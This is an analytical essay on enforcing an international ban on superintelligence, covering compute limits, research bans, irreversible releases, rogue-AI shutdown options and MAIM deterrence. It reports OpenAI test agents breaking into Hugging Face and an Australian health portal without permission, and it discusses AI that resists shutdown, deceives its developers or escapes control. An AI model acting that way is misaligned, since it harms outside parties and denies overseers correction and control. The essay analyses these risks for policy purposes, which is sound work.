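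Scher and colleagues set their limit on training compute slightly below what well-known models such as DeepSeek-V3 used (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. As a precedent for using a number, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. However, better algorithms let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a better model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion does as much damage today as it did in 1974.

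The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the main limit, and many of them were free to download. The drafters accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. The models may still improve within the limit on further training. The newsletter post cites a 2023 estimate that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training would.

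### Lowering the limits over time

To keep excluding the same capabilities, a limit on computing power has to fall as fast as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would propose changes and an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree to them. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This should be fast enough, since even if the computing power needed fell 60-fold a year, it would fall by less than a third in 30 days. But either country could veto a lower limit, and might do so if the limit would shut down work that its own companies had come to depend on.

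To judge how far to lower the limit, the technical body would need to know how fast methods were improving. The draft allows supervised runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the draft, these runs would give inspectors some idea of the state of the art. But the inspectors would learn little about a method that its inventors kept secret.

The limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100-equivalents, is already low but would also have to fall. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s could train a model of 10²² FLOP in about a week and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years, which is slow enough to discourage most people. If methods became a hundred times more efficient, the same chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about a week. If efficiency tripled each year, governments would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one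 after three years to keep the original margin. If efficiency rose 16-fold each year, they would have to cut it to one chip after the first year.

Scher and colleagues recognise that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anybody could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The evidence that small projects gain less from new methods gives some reason to think home computers would take longer to become dangerous than the trend suggests, but a treaty intended to last for decades can't rely on that.

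Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They worry most about jumps because a steady decline in the computing power needed would give governments time to see that their limits were failing. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start. Humans learn from much less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must be possible in principle.

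### Training across many small sites

As the computing power needed falls, a project can also split its work among more and smaller sites, but those sites have to communicate over slower links. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates constantly, so developers keep them close together and connect them with very fast cables. Sending a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 11 minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Scattered sites therefore have to work alone for longer and combine their results less often, which may make the training less efficient.

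The largest training run on scattered machines so far used about 0.1 per cent of the computing power of a frontier run. That is far too little to build one of today's best models, but it may be enough to violate a strict treaty. If frontier runs take around 10²⁷ operations, a run a thousandth that size takes about 10²⁴, which is the limit in the MIRI draft.

A state could do this on a larger scale. With 625 groups of 16 H100s, it would have 10,000 chips for a little over $300 million. Even if slow connections cut the groups' normal speed by four-fifths, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The draft treaty would count them as a single illegal cluster because they would be working together. But an inspector who found one group would see only 16 chips, which is within the allowance, and would have to discover its connection to the others.

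Better methods for scattered training would also weaken inspections of legal data centres. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore fit a data centre with slow cables, so that its owner could run existing models for customers but not train new ones. This check would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on scattered training.

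### Restricting the research itself

If better methods will eventually make any limit on chips ineffective, governments could try to stop people from finding those methods. This is the most controversial part of the MIRI draft, which says that banning research is normally a bad idea but argues that a limit on hardware alone would let progress continue through algorithms.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, another of the draft's authors, tested whether chip limits would slow research. He looked up how much computing power researchers had used to develop the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100s, and about two-thirds took fewer than 16, the number that the draft lets anybody own unsupervised. By this count, enforcing the chip limits perfectly would have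 blocked only about a third of the innovations.

But the count gives every innovation equal weight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also by Scher, notes that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. Some of the most valuable innovations may also show their full benefit only at large scale, as the transformer did. The third that chip limits would block could therefore matter more than the other two-thirds. Even so, Barnett's finding makes it hard to argue that chip limits alone would stop progress.

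The draft's category of "restricted research" includes work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Some of this research would be banned outright, and some could continue under supervision. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as the research didn't advance general capabilities.

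A list of approved techniques would support the ban. Anybody who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on the list. This would catch a project that developed new methods on a few hidden chips and then needed a large legal data centre to apply them, but not one that had enough hidden chips to apply them itself.

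The draft also proposes that governments keep in touch with the few hundred researchers it describes as critical. In an interview it cites, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large budget. Officials could interview these researchers and track where they work. Governments might also pay them to do something else. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

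Even partial success could delay progress considerably. If losing the 500 best people slowed algorithmic progress to a third of its present rate, as the MIRI researcher guesses, a hundredfold improvement would take about 13 years instead of 4.2 at the lowest rate, and five years instead of 1.7 at 16 times a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* offers a speculative guess that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which would slow progress further. But a law would not deter a government's own secret project if the government didn't intend to enforce the law against it.

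### Checking that the research has stopped

Eight of the paper's 28 methods are for finding secret projects, twelve are for watching declared organisations, and five are for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three are meant to keep dangerous AI, algorithms and data from spreading. By the paper's account, five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is having leaders announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even when a superior orders it.

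For secret projects, the paper relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. It suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Police could also run sting operations in which they pretend to recruit for an illegal project and see who accepts. The paper also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

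Declared organisations would be easier to watch. Full-time auditors could work inside former AI companies, much as resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read all the code employees wrote and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw the real code, that employees couldn't trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

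Data would be the hardest thing to check. If the newsletter post is right that most of the recent progress came from better data, a ban enforced only against new algorithms would miss most of that progress. The MIRI draft covers methods of selecting and generating data. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that improvements in data could be difficult to detect, and that methods for proving which data went into a model need more work before inspectors can use them.

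Scher is unsure how well all this would work and thinks the hardest problem is secret data centres, where researchers could test ideas unobserved.

### Objections to research limits

Nobody has yet defined the forbidden research precisely. The MIRI researcher acknowledges that the team has no good working definition, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves the definition open. Reviewers would often have to predict what a discovery might lead to. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a reviewer could easily have approved it as AI for a particular purpose.

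The list of approved techniques partly avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to check whether a new method is on the list, not decide whether it is dangerous. However, the list applies only above 10²² FLOP, and about two-thirds of the innovations that Barnett studied took less than that. Most new ideas would therefore appear below the threshold, where reviewers would have to rely on judgement and might not see the work at all.

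A ban could severely restrict scientific freedom. Researchers might go to prison for work that is legal and admired today, and the methods of checking compliance include secure rooms where employees can't bring their phones and software that monitors their computers. The paper warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that a small group in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom far more. This is a good reply for people who already think superintelligence is close, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

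The United States has tried to restrict technical knowledge before, with mixed results. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. When a magazine tried to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government sued to stop it, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The courts never settled whether the law was constitutional. The United States also used arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996, and strong encryption is now in every web browser. Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that a bomb also needs rare materials, while a new AI training method needs only chips. A leak does more damage when the method needs fewer of them.

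AI that can do research would make the limits much harder to enforce. Watching several hundred human researchers is feasible, but anybody with the model's file and some chips can copy an AI researcher. Monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and inspectors could scan everything AI systems wrote in declared data centres for signs of forbidden research. But a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every small group of chips in the world to be confident of catching it.

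Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from building AI that is good at research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests, as one possibility, limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. The paper acknowledges that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Such a rule would also apply only to new models, so its value depends on governments adopting it before companies have trained a model that can do the research.

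## Results that cannot be undone

Governments would find it hard to take back a finished model, whether or not it could do research. Premise 4 of the argument is the similar, more general claim that nobody can undo a catastrophic result once a project has produced it. A ban would have to take effect before the point of no return, after which stopping the project no longer prevents the harm.

The timing model assumed that a project reaches the point of no return when it finishes, but that point may come earlier or later. In the example, a hidden project finishes in month 18 and governments are ready to stop it in month 21. If its owners needed another six months to do anything catastrophic with the finished model, governments would still be able to stop them with three months to spare. But if somebody copied a nearly finished version in month 15 and took it abroad, closing the project in month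 16 would achieve little. R should therefore run to the point of no return.

### Stopping, recalling and repairing

"Nobody can undo it" may mean that nobody can stop the project, that nobody can recall what it made, or that nobody can repair the harm. Each of these claims can be true when the others are false, though people often confuse them.

Germany and Japan could not stop the Manhattan Project, but the bombs it built stayed under one government's control, and the United States has since dismantled most of the warheads it ever made. Governments could order factories to stop making the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, but nobody can collect what has already escaped into the air. Those chemicals break down over decades, so the ozone layer is slowly recovering. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials could have closed the plant, but that would not have reversed the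 deaths of more than 60 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another.

Premise 4 requires harm that is catastrophic and irreversible. A product that nobody can recall does not guarantee such harm, but it makes it much harder to prevent. It lets people outside the project cause that harm years after the project has ended.

### Published and stolen models

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, neither the developer nor any government can find every copy. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is nearly six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but a treaty signed now couldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

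No published model is known to have caused a catastrophe. The risk that a future ban will come too late depends on how soon open models match the abilities of the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had estimated earlier. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

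Newer comparisons of particular skills give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October). The cybersecurity figure matters more here because cyberattacks are one of the main reasons governments might want to restrict a model.

Suppose a company finishes the first clearly dangerous model in January and keeps it closed. If the usual lag holds, somebody will publish a comparable model between May and August. Governments that needed nine months to agree on a ban and carry it out would be ready in October, when copies of that model would already be on computers all over the world. They could do better by first adopting a narrower rule against publication, but they would still have to recognise the danger and get every country whose developers were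 close behind to agree.

The lag is an average of past releases, and developers don't have to publish their models. Alibaba, for example, has published many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. If companies became more cautious as their models became more dangerous, the lag could grow or open releases at the frontier could stop. However, one company's release would be enough to make a dangerous model available, and its competitors' restraint might give that company more reason to publish.

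Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and the owner may not notice the theft because it still has the original. But a thief usually has reason not to share them. If a single government holds the stolen model and other governments find out, they at least know whom to threaten or bargain with, whereas a published model has too many holders for that.

A ban also cannot undo the publication of a method, because nobody can make researchers forget it. A method is less immediately useful than a finished model, since its readers still have to pay for training, but it may be useful for longer because they can apply it to later models too.

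### What chips still control

Anyone who holds a dangerous model still needs chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills the memory of at least 13 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. The MIRI draft lets anyone own up to 16 chips without supervision. But a group of 13 chips can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Running 10,000 such groups would take 130,000 chips and, at a kilowatt per chip, 130 MW of power, and a site of that size would be hard to hide.

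Control over chips therefore defends against some dangers better than others. It can prevent a small group from running thousands of AI researchers or attacking thousands of companies at once. It does much less when a single good answer, such as a workable design for a pathogen, is enough to do great harm. It also weakens over time, because more efficient methods let the same chips do more.

### Two delays at OpenAI

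An AI system may also do harm that nobody intended. Vermeer, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, calls an AI system "rogue" if it operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers only the most extreme cases. The incidents so far have been much milder, but they show that people may take a long time to notice that something has gone wrong.

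From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

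According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff who responded to the alert decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about some of what the team had seen. Parts of the company therefore had relevant evidence for about eight weeks before anyone connected it to an attack.

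The other delay was longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened files without permission on an Australian government portal for health statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found this during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) says that the company learned of the intrusion in August and emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The national cyber security centre heard five days later. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that an official inquiry will examine why. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen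 patient records.

In the timing model, declared projects are detected immediately because everyone knows where they are. But these incidents show that even the developer may not know what its AI is doing. Nine days is short for a project that lasts years, but a model's weights can be sent over a fast connection in minutes. A rule that lets declared projects continue under supervision would need monitoring that works within minutes or hours, and a duty to tell other governments quickly. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* reports that in some other cases OpenAI chose not to disclose what its agents had done. Better monitoring inside the company would not have helped the outsiders in those cases.

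Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the relevant evaluations, the same day as the July alert. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It could do this because the agents were running on computers it controlled. A developer could not do the same if copies of a model were running on other people's machines.

The incidents provide little evidence of how long it would take to find a secret project. OpenAI was searching its own records for the behaviour of its own systems, and nobody had tried to hide a building full of chips from it. A foreign intelligence service would have neither the records nor the company's cooperation. The known cases also include only those that somebody discovered and disclosed, so they don't establish a typical delay even for declared projects.

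If a secret project's AI attacked outsiders, other governments might more easily notice that a dangerous system existed, but they could still not know whom to act against. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, but it learned who was responsible from OpenAI. A government with a secret project to protect would not volunteer that information. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American officials advising the president. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could decide on an international response.

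### Stopping a system that has spread

If a dangerous system had copied itself around the world, shutting down the original project would not stop the copies. Vermeer examined three responses that the United States could perhaps carry out alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that fights the rogue system. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

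A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much it would damage data centres without trying it. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, who would lose much of their own electricity and communications. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

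The internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but that some data would still get through by other routes. Shutting down the internet's address directory looks more practical, since the United States hosts 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers. But the directory exists mainly because people remember names more easily than numbers, and a capable AI might not need it. Either kind of shutdown would cause great harm to banks, emergency services and industry. Neither would remove copies of the AI that had already spread, and people would have to find and remove these without the internet to coordinate the work.

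Specialised AI could compete with the rogue system for computing power or delete it wherever it was found. This would do less damage than the other options, but nobody has shown that it would work against a sophisticated opponent. The specialised AI might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan their response together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

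This is good evidence for premise 4 in the cases that Vermeer considers, where a system has spread worldwide and can survive without people to maintain it. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they would not reach everywhere. Such measures might reach much further under a strong agreement on chips. If nearly all AI chips were in monitored buildings, governments would know where to cut the power, and a rogue system would then have only hidden chips and ordinary computers to run on. An early rule could therefore make an escape easier to reverse even if it failed to prevent one, but governments would need an inventory of chips and agreed procedures before the escape.

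### Whether there is a single point of no return

Critics can object that the idea of a point of no return is misleading, because releasing a model does no harm by itself. The harm depends on what people do with the model, how many chips they have, and how well everyone else has prepared. If so, a late rule would still prevent part of the damage, as the Montreal Protocol did.

Defenders seem able to respond in time to many dangers from published models. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If open models stay six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, defenders with access to the closed models have about half a year to find and repair weaknesses first. Defenders can also use open models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face's investigators ran a published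 Chinese model on their own hardware because commercial services could not tell them apart from attackers. Defence is slower in biology. Companies can often fix a program within days, but vaccinating a population takes at least months, so releasing a model that helped people make pathogens would come much closer to being irreversible.

The disagreement is partly about whether harm rises gradually or all at once. Suppose a ban cuts the number of chips running a dangerous model from a million to 10,000. The ban prevents 99 per cent of the harm if harm is proportional to the number of chips, but it does not prevent a catastrophe that needs only 5,000 chips.

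People who expect superintelligence to resist correction believe this danger begins at a threshold. A system with goals that its makers did not intend would have a reason to stop them from changing it or switching it off, since either would keep it from reaching those goals. It could also adapt to people's defences, so preparation would help much less than it does against human criminals. This concern extends beyond people who propose bans. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a RAND witness told American lawmakers that a misaligned AI with human-level general abilities could, in an extreme case, resist being turned off.

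A system that resists being switched off could still fail, however. If it runs in a single data centre, it depends on people to supply its electricity and replace its broken parts. According to Vermeer, an AI would be an existential threat if it had deep access to important systems and could keep going without human maintenance. Few robots can do such maintenance today, which suggests that the first system to resist would appear some time before one that people could not stop. People may not use that time, because a system able to deceive its developers might cooperate until it no longer needed them, and people would see no reason to switch it off while they still could.

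If that happened, the result could become irreversible before the developer released anything, perhaps while its own staff were using the system for research. Nobody outside the company would have a copy yet, so closing that one company's data centres in time would be enough to prevent it. Whether anyone closed them would depend on the company and its government.

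## Projects that are known but cannot be made to stop

Premise 5 of the argument is that if a project's owners refuse to stop, others might be unable to stop it even if they knew about it. In the timing model, such a project cannot be stopped in time when R, the time it still needs, is less than E, the response time.

Governments may be unable to stop a project because it occupies too many sites, lies too deep underground, or is so advanced that it would survive the loss of its main site. They may also be able to destroy it but unwilling, because they expect the attack to start a war. Better weapons can help governments that are unable to stop a project, but they don't make war with a nuclear power more acceptable. An earlier rule doesn't help much either when governments are unwilling. If they will never attack and nothing milder works, E is infinite, so the size of R makes no difference.

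The largest AI projects continue today mostly because governments are unwilling to stop them. They run in the United States and China, in huge buildings whose locations are public. Either country could destroy the other's data centres, but both have nuclear weapons, so an attack would risk nuclear war.

### Denial and punishment

Governments would rather deter a project than destroy it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that its project would fail, for example because somebody would sabotage every training run. Deterrence by punishment persuades it that even a successful project would leave it worse off, for example because of sanctions or attacks on its armed forces. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it has to make failure almost certain, because the prospect of delay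 may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world.

Either kind of threat needs a red line, meaning an action that triggers the response. According to MIRI, nobody should be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and others must be able to see when someone crosses it. The target also has to believe that the threat is real and that the response would harm it more than the project would benefit it.

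Governments could escalate their response in steps. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, starts with extra inspections, like those in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets come next, and destroying AI infrastructure is the last resort. Each step gives the target a chance to back down but also takes time. If governments gave diplomacy three months, sanctions six and military preparations another three, they would strike after a year. Preparing the strike while waiting for the sanctions to work could cut this to nine months.

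### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of how states might stop each other's AI projects relies on sabotage rather than a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project before the project succeeds, so the state doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike.

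*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use them, and would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore rather attack a project to build superintelligence than wait. The paper says this situation may soon exist between the major powers. It denies that it advocates attacks, and its recommendations are meant to make the situation more stable.

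The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without humans. Hendrycks has written that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. They would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The plan also includes regular communication between rivals and building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

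Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on the AI race.

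If AI projects were hard to sabotage, denial would no longer work. Rivals would have to threaten punishment instead, or attack before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. One defender of the plan therefore argues that states should keep their projects vulnerable by concentrating their chips, disclosing the chips' location and not fortifying the sites. On this view, a state that fortified its data centres anyway would reveal its hostile intentions. The argument is consistent, but the plan would require a government to leave its most valuable industry exposed to its main rival.

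### Objections to MAIM

Critics say a recursion makes a poor red line. MIRI argues that once AI systems are already doing the research, it is about as late as anyone could react, and that progress towards that point is gradual. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, and it is hard to say which percentage would have justified an attack. Rivals would also have to judge a foreign model's abilities from a distance, even though its own developers often can't predict them.

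Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Regular talks could also clarify what each side would tolerate. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but rivals would still have to notice that a line had been crossed. That would be easy if the American power grid failed, but a company can automate its research without any visible change to the building.

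AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to misread the evidence. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might count chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, as it apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Each side would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on bad evidence.

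Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but say that any race to superintelligence would create them, with or without MAIM. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the recursion actually takes. If governments need nine months to respond, they could disrupt one that takes two years but not one that takes six months.

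Even a well-timed attack may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The essay's author has seen players in two strategy exercises sabotage each other repeatedly, which slowed AI development but never halted it.

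The value of a delay depends on how often the attacker can repeat it. Suppose a project needs 18 months, and every six months a rival destroys four months' work. The project then makes only two months' progress every six months, and finishes after 42 months. If each attack destroyed six months' work, it would never finish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists repeated sabotage as an open question, since the victim would presumably improve its defences after each attack. It also warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they would need.

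In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Countries see training AI as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They add that the United States could reject the arrangement, harden its sites and promise massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change as officials grasp the stakes, and that trying to dominate everyone else through superintelligence is itself aggression. Norms may well change, but perhaps too late to make the threat credible.

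Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a further objection. A state that stops voluntarily loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. It might therefore do better to carry on, since the attack may fail or never come. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because the threat makes the state spend money on defence and steers it away from the riskiest methods. In effect, they concede that a determined state might not stop. MAIM would then help a ban mainly by lengthening R.

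The delay might not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let states do more with smaller projects. It acknowledges that a race without deterrence also raises the risk of war.

Other researchers at RAND want to give rivals less to gain from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes doing this by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. This approach may well make war less likely, but an industry that could survive a Chinese attack could also survive an attempt to enforce a ban, so resilience would make premise 5 more likely to hold.

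### A coalition with earlier red lines

MIRI agrees with MAIM's premise that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but thinks they should act much sooner. *Refining MAIM* suggests placing the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both far more easily than they can monitor research. A state without a large data centre is also still far from superintelligence, so an attack or a blockade could stop it from getting there. The drawback is that everybody would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

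Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would make the threat. MIRI imagines the coalition telling other countries that unless they accept monitoring of their AI infrastructure, it will do almost anything to stop them from developing superintelligence, including destroying that infrastructure. The coalition would carry out this threat even if the target might retaliate. Members would face a similar demand, which MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint", to prove that they weren't doing dangerous work.

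Threatening to attack any country that refuses to admit inspectors would largely solve the problem of detection, because a refusal is much easier to observe than automated research. But a country might refuse because it has military secrets or resents the demand. The coalition would then have to attack a country that might be innocent, or back down and lose credibility. A mistake on this scale is possible. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years earlier.

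The threat also depends on what leaders believe. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist today, but expects leaders to enforce it aggressively if they come to share even part of its fear of extinction. Leaders who share this fear have little reason to build superintelligence. The threat is aimed at leaders who think the danger is exaggerated, and they would have to believe that others feared it enough to risk a war.

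The two leading members would be the hardest to coerce. If China broke the agreement, the United States would face the same nuclear-armed opponent as under MAIM, and China would face the same problem if the United States broke it. In a separate essay on countries outside the agreement, MIRI notes that members who doubted they could stop a violator might abandon the agreement and join the race. A project could therefore bring down the agreement as soon as other members thought they couldn't stop it, long before the project was finished.

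### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, introduced the term "zone of immunity" around 2011 for the stage at which Iran's nuclear programme would be beyond a military strike. Iran was moving uranium enrichment to Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Barak argued that Israel had to decide before the move was complete, even if Iran was still years from a bomb. American officials felt less hurried, partly because the United States had much heavier bombs. Whether a programme is immune therefore depends on who might attack it.

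The timing model needs only a small change to include this. Let Z be the time until no one willing to stop a known project is still able to. The project is then out of reach when either R or Z is less than E. Suppose a country openly begins an 18-month project and others need nine months to respond. Normally they would have nine months to spare. But if the country can move everything into a fortified site within six months, when the project still has a year to go, they will be three months too late.

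A large AI project would be harder to hide in a mountain than an enrichment plant like Iran's, because an enrichment plant needs little electricity, while a large data centre would need a great deal of power and cooling. Attackers who couldn't reach the chips could still hit the power lines and cooling equipment outside, though the owner might repair these within weeks.

Dispersal seems a more likely route to immunity. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, a project could spread its work across so many small sites that attackers could never destroy enough of them. It would also be much harder to stop once it had copies of a dangerous model in several countries. More advanced AI might also help protect itself, for example by defending its owner's networks or giving its owner a cyberweapon that deterred attacks. An early rule would therefore catch projects while they still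 depend on a few large buildings.

For a project in a nuclear-armed state, Z may be zero from the beginning, at least for military attacks. Other measures could still work. A coalition that controlled the chip factories could stop supplying the project, even one built inside a mountain. But chips last for years, so a blockade would do little against a project that already had the chips it needed.

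### Four nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and MIRI cites both Iran and North Korea as precedents. Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria are also relevant.

| Programme | How far it had got | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor nearly finished, not yet running | Israel bombed the reactor | Iraq lost the reactor and turned to secret enrichment |
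| Syria, 2007 | Reactor nearly finished, not yet running | Israel bombed the reactor | Syria is not known to have tried again |
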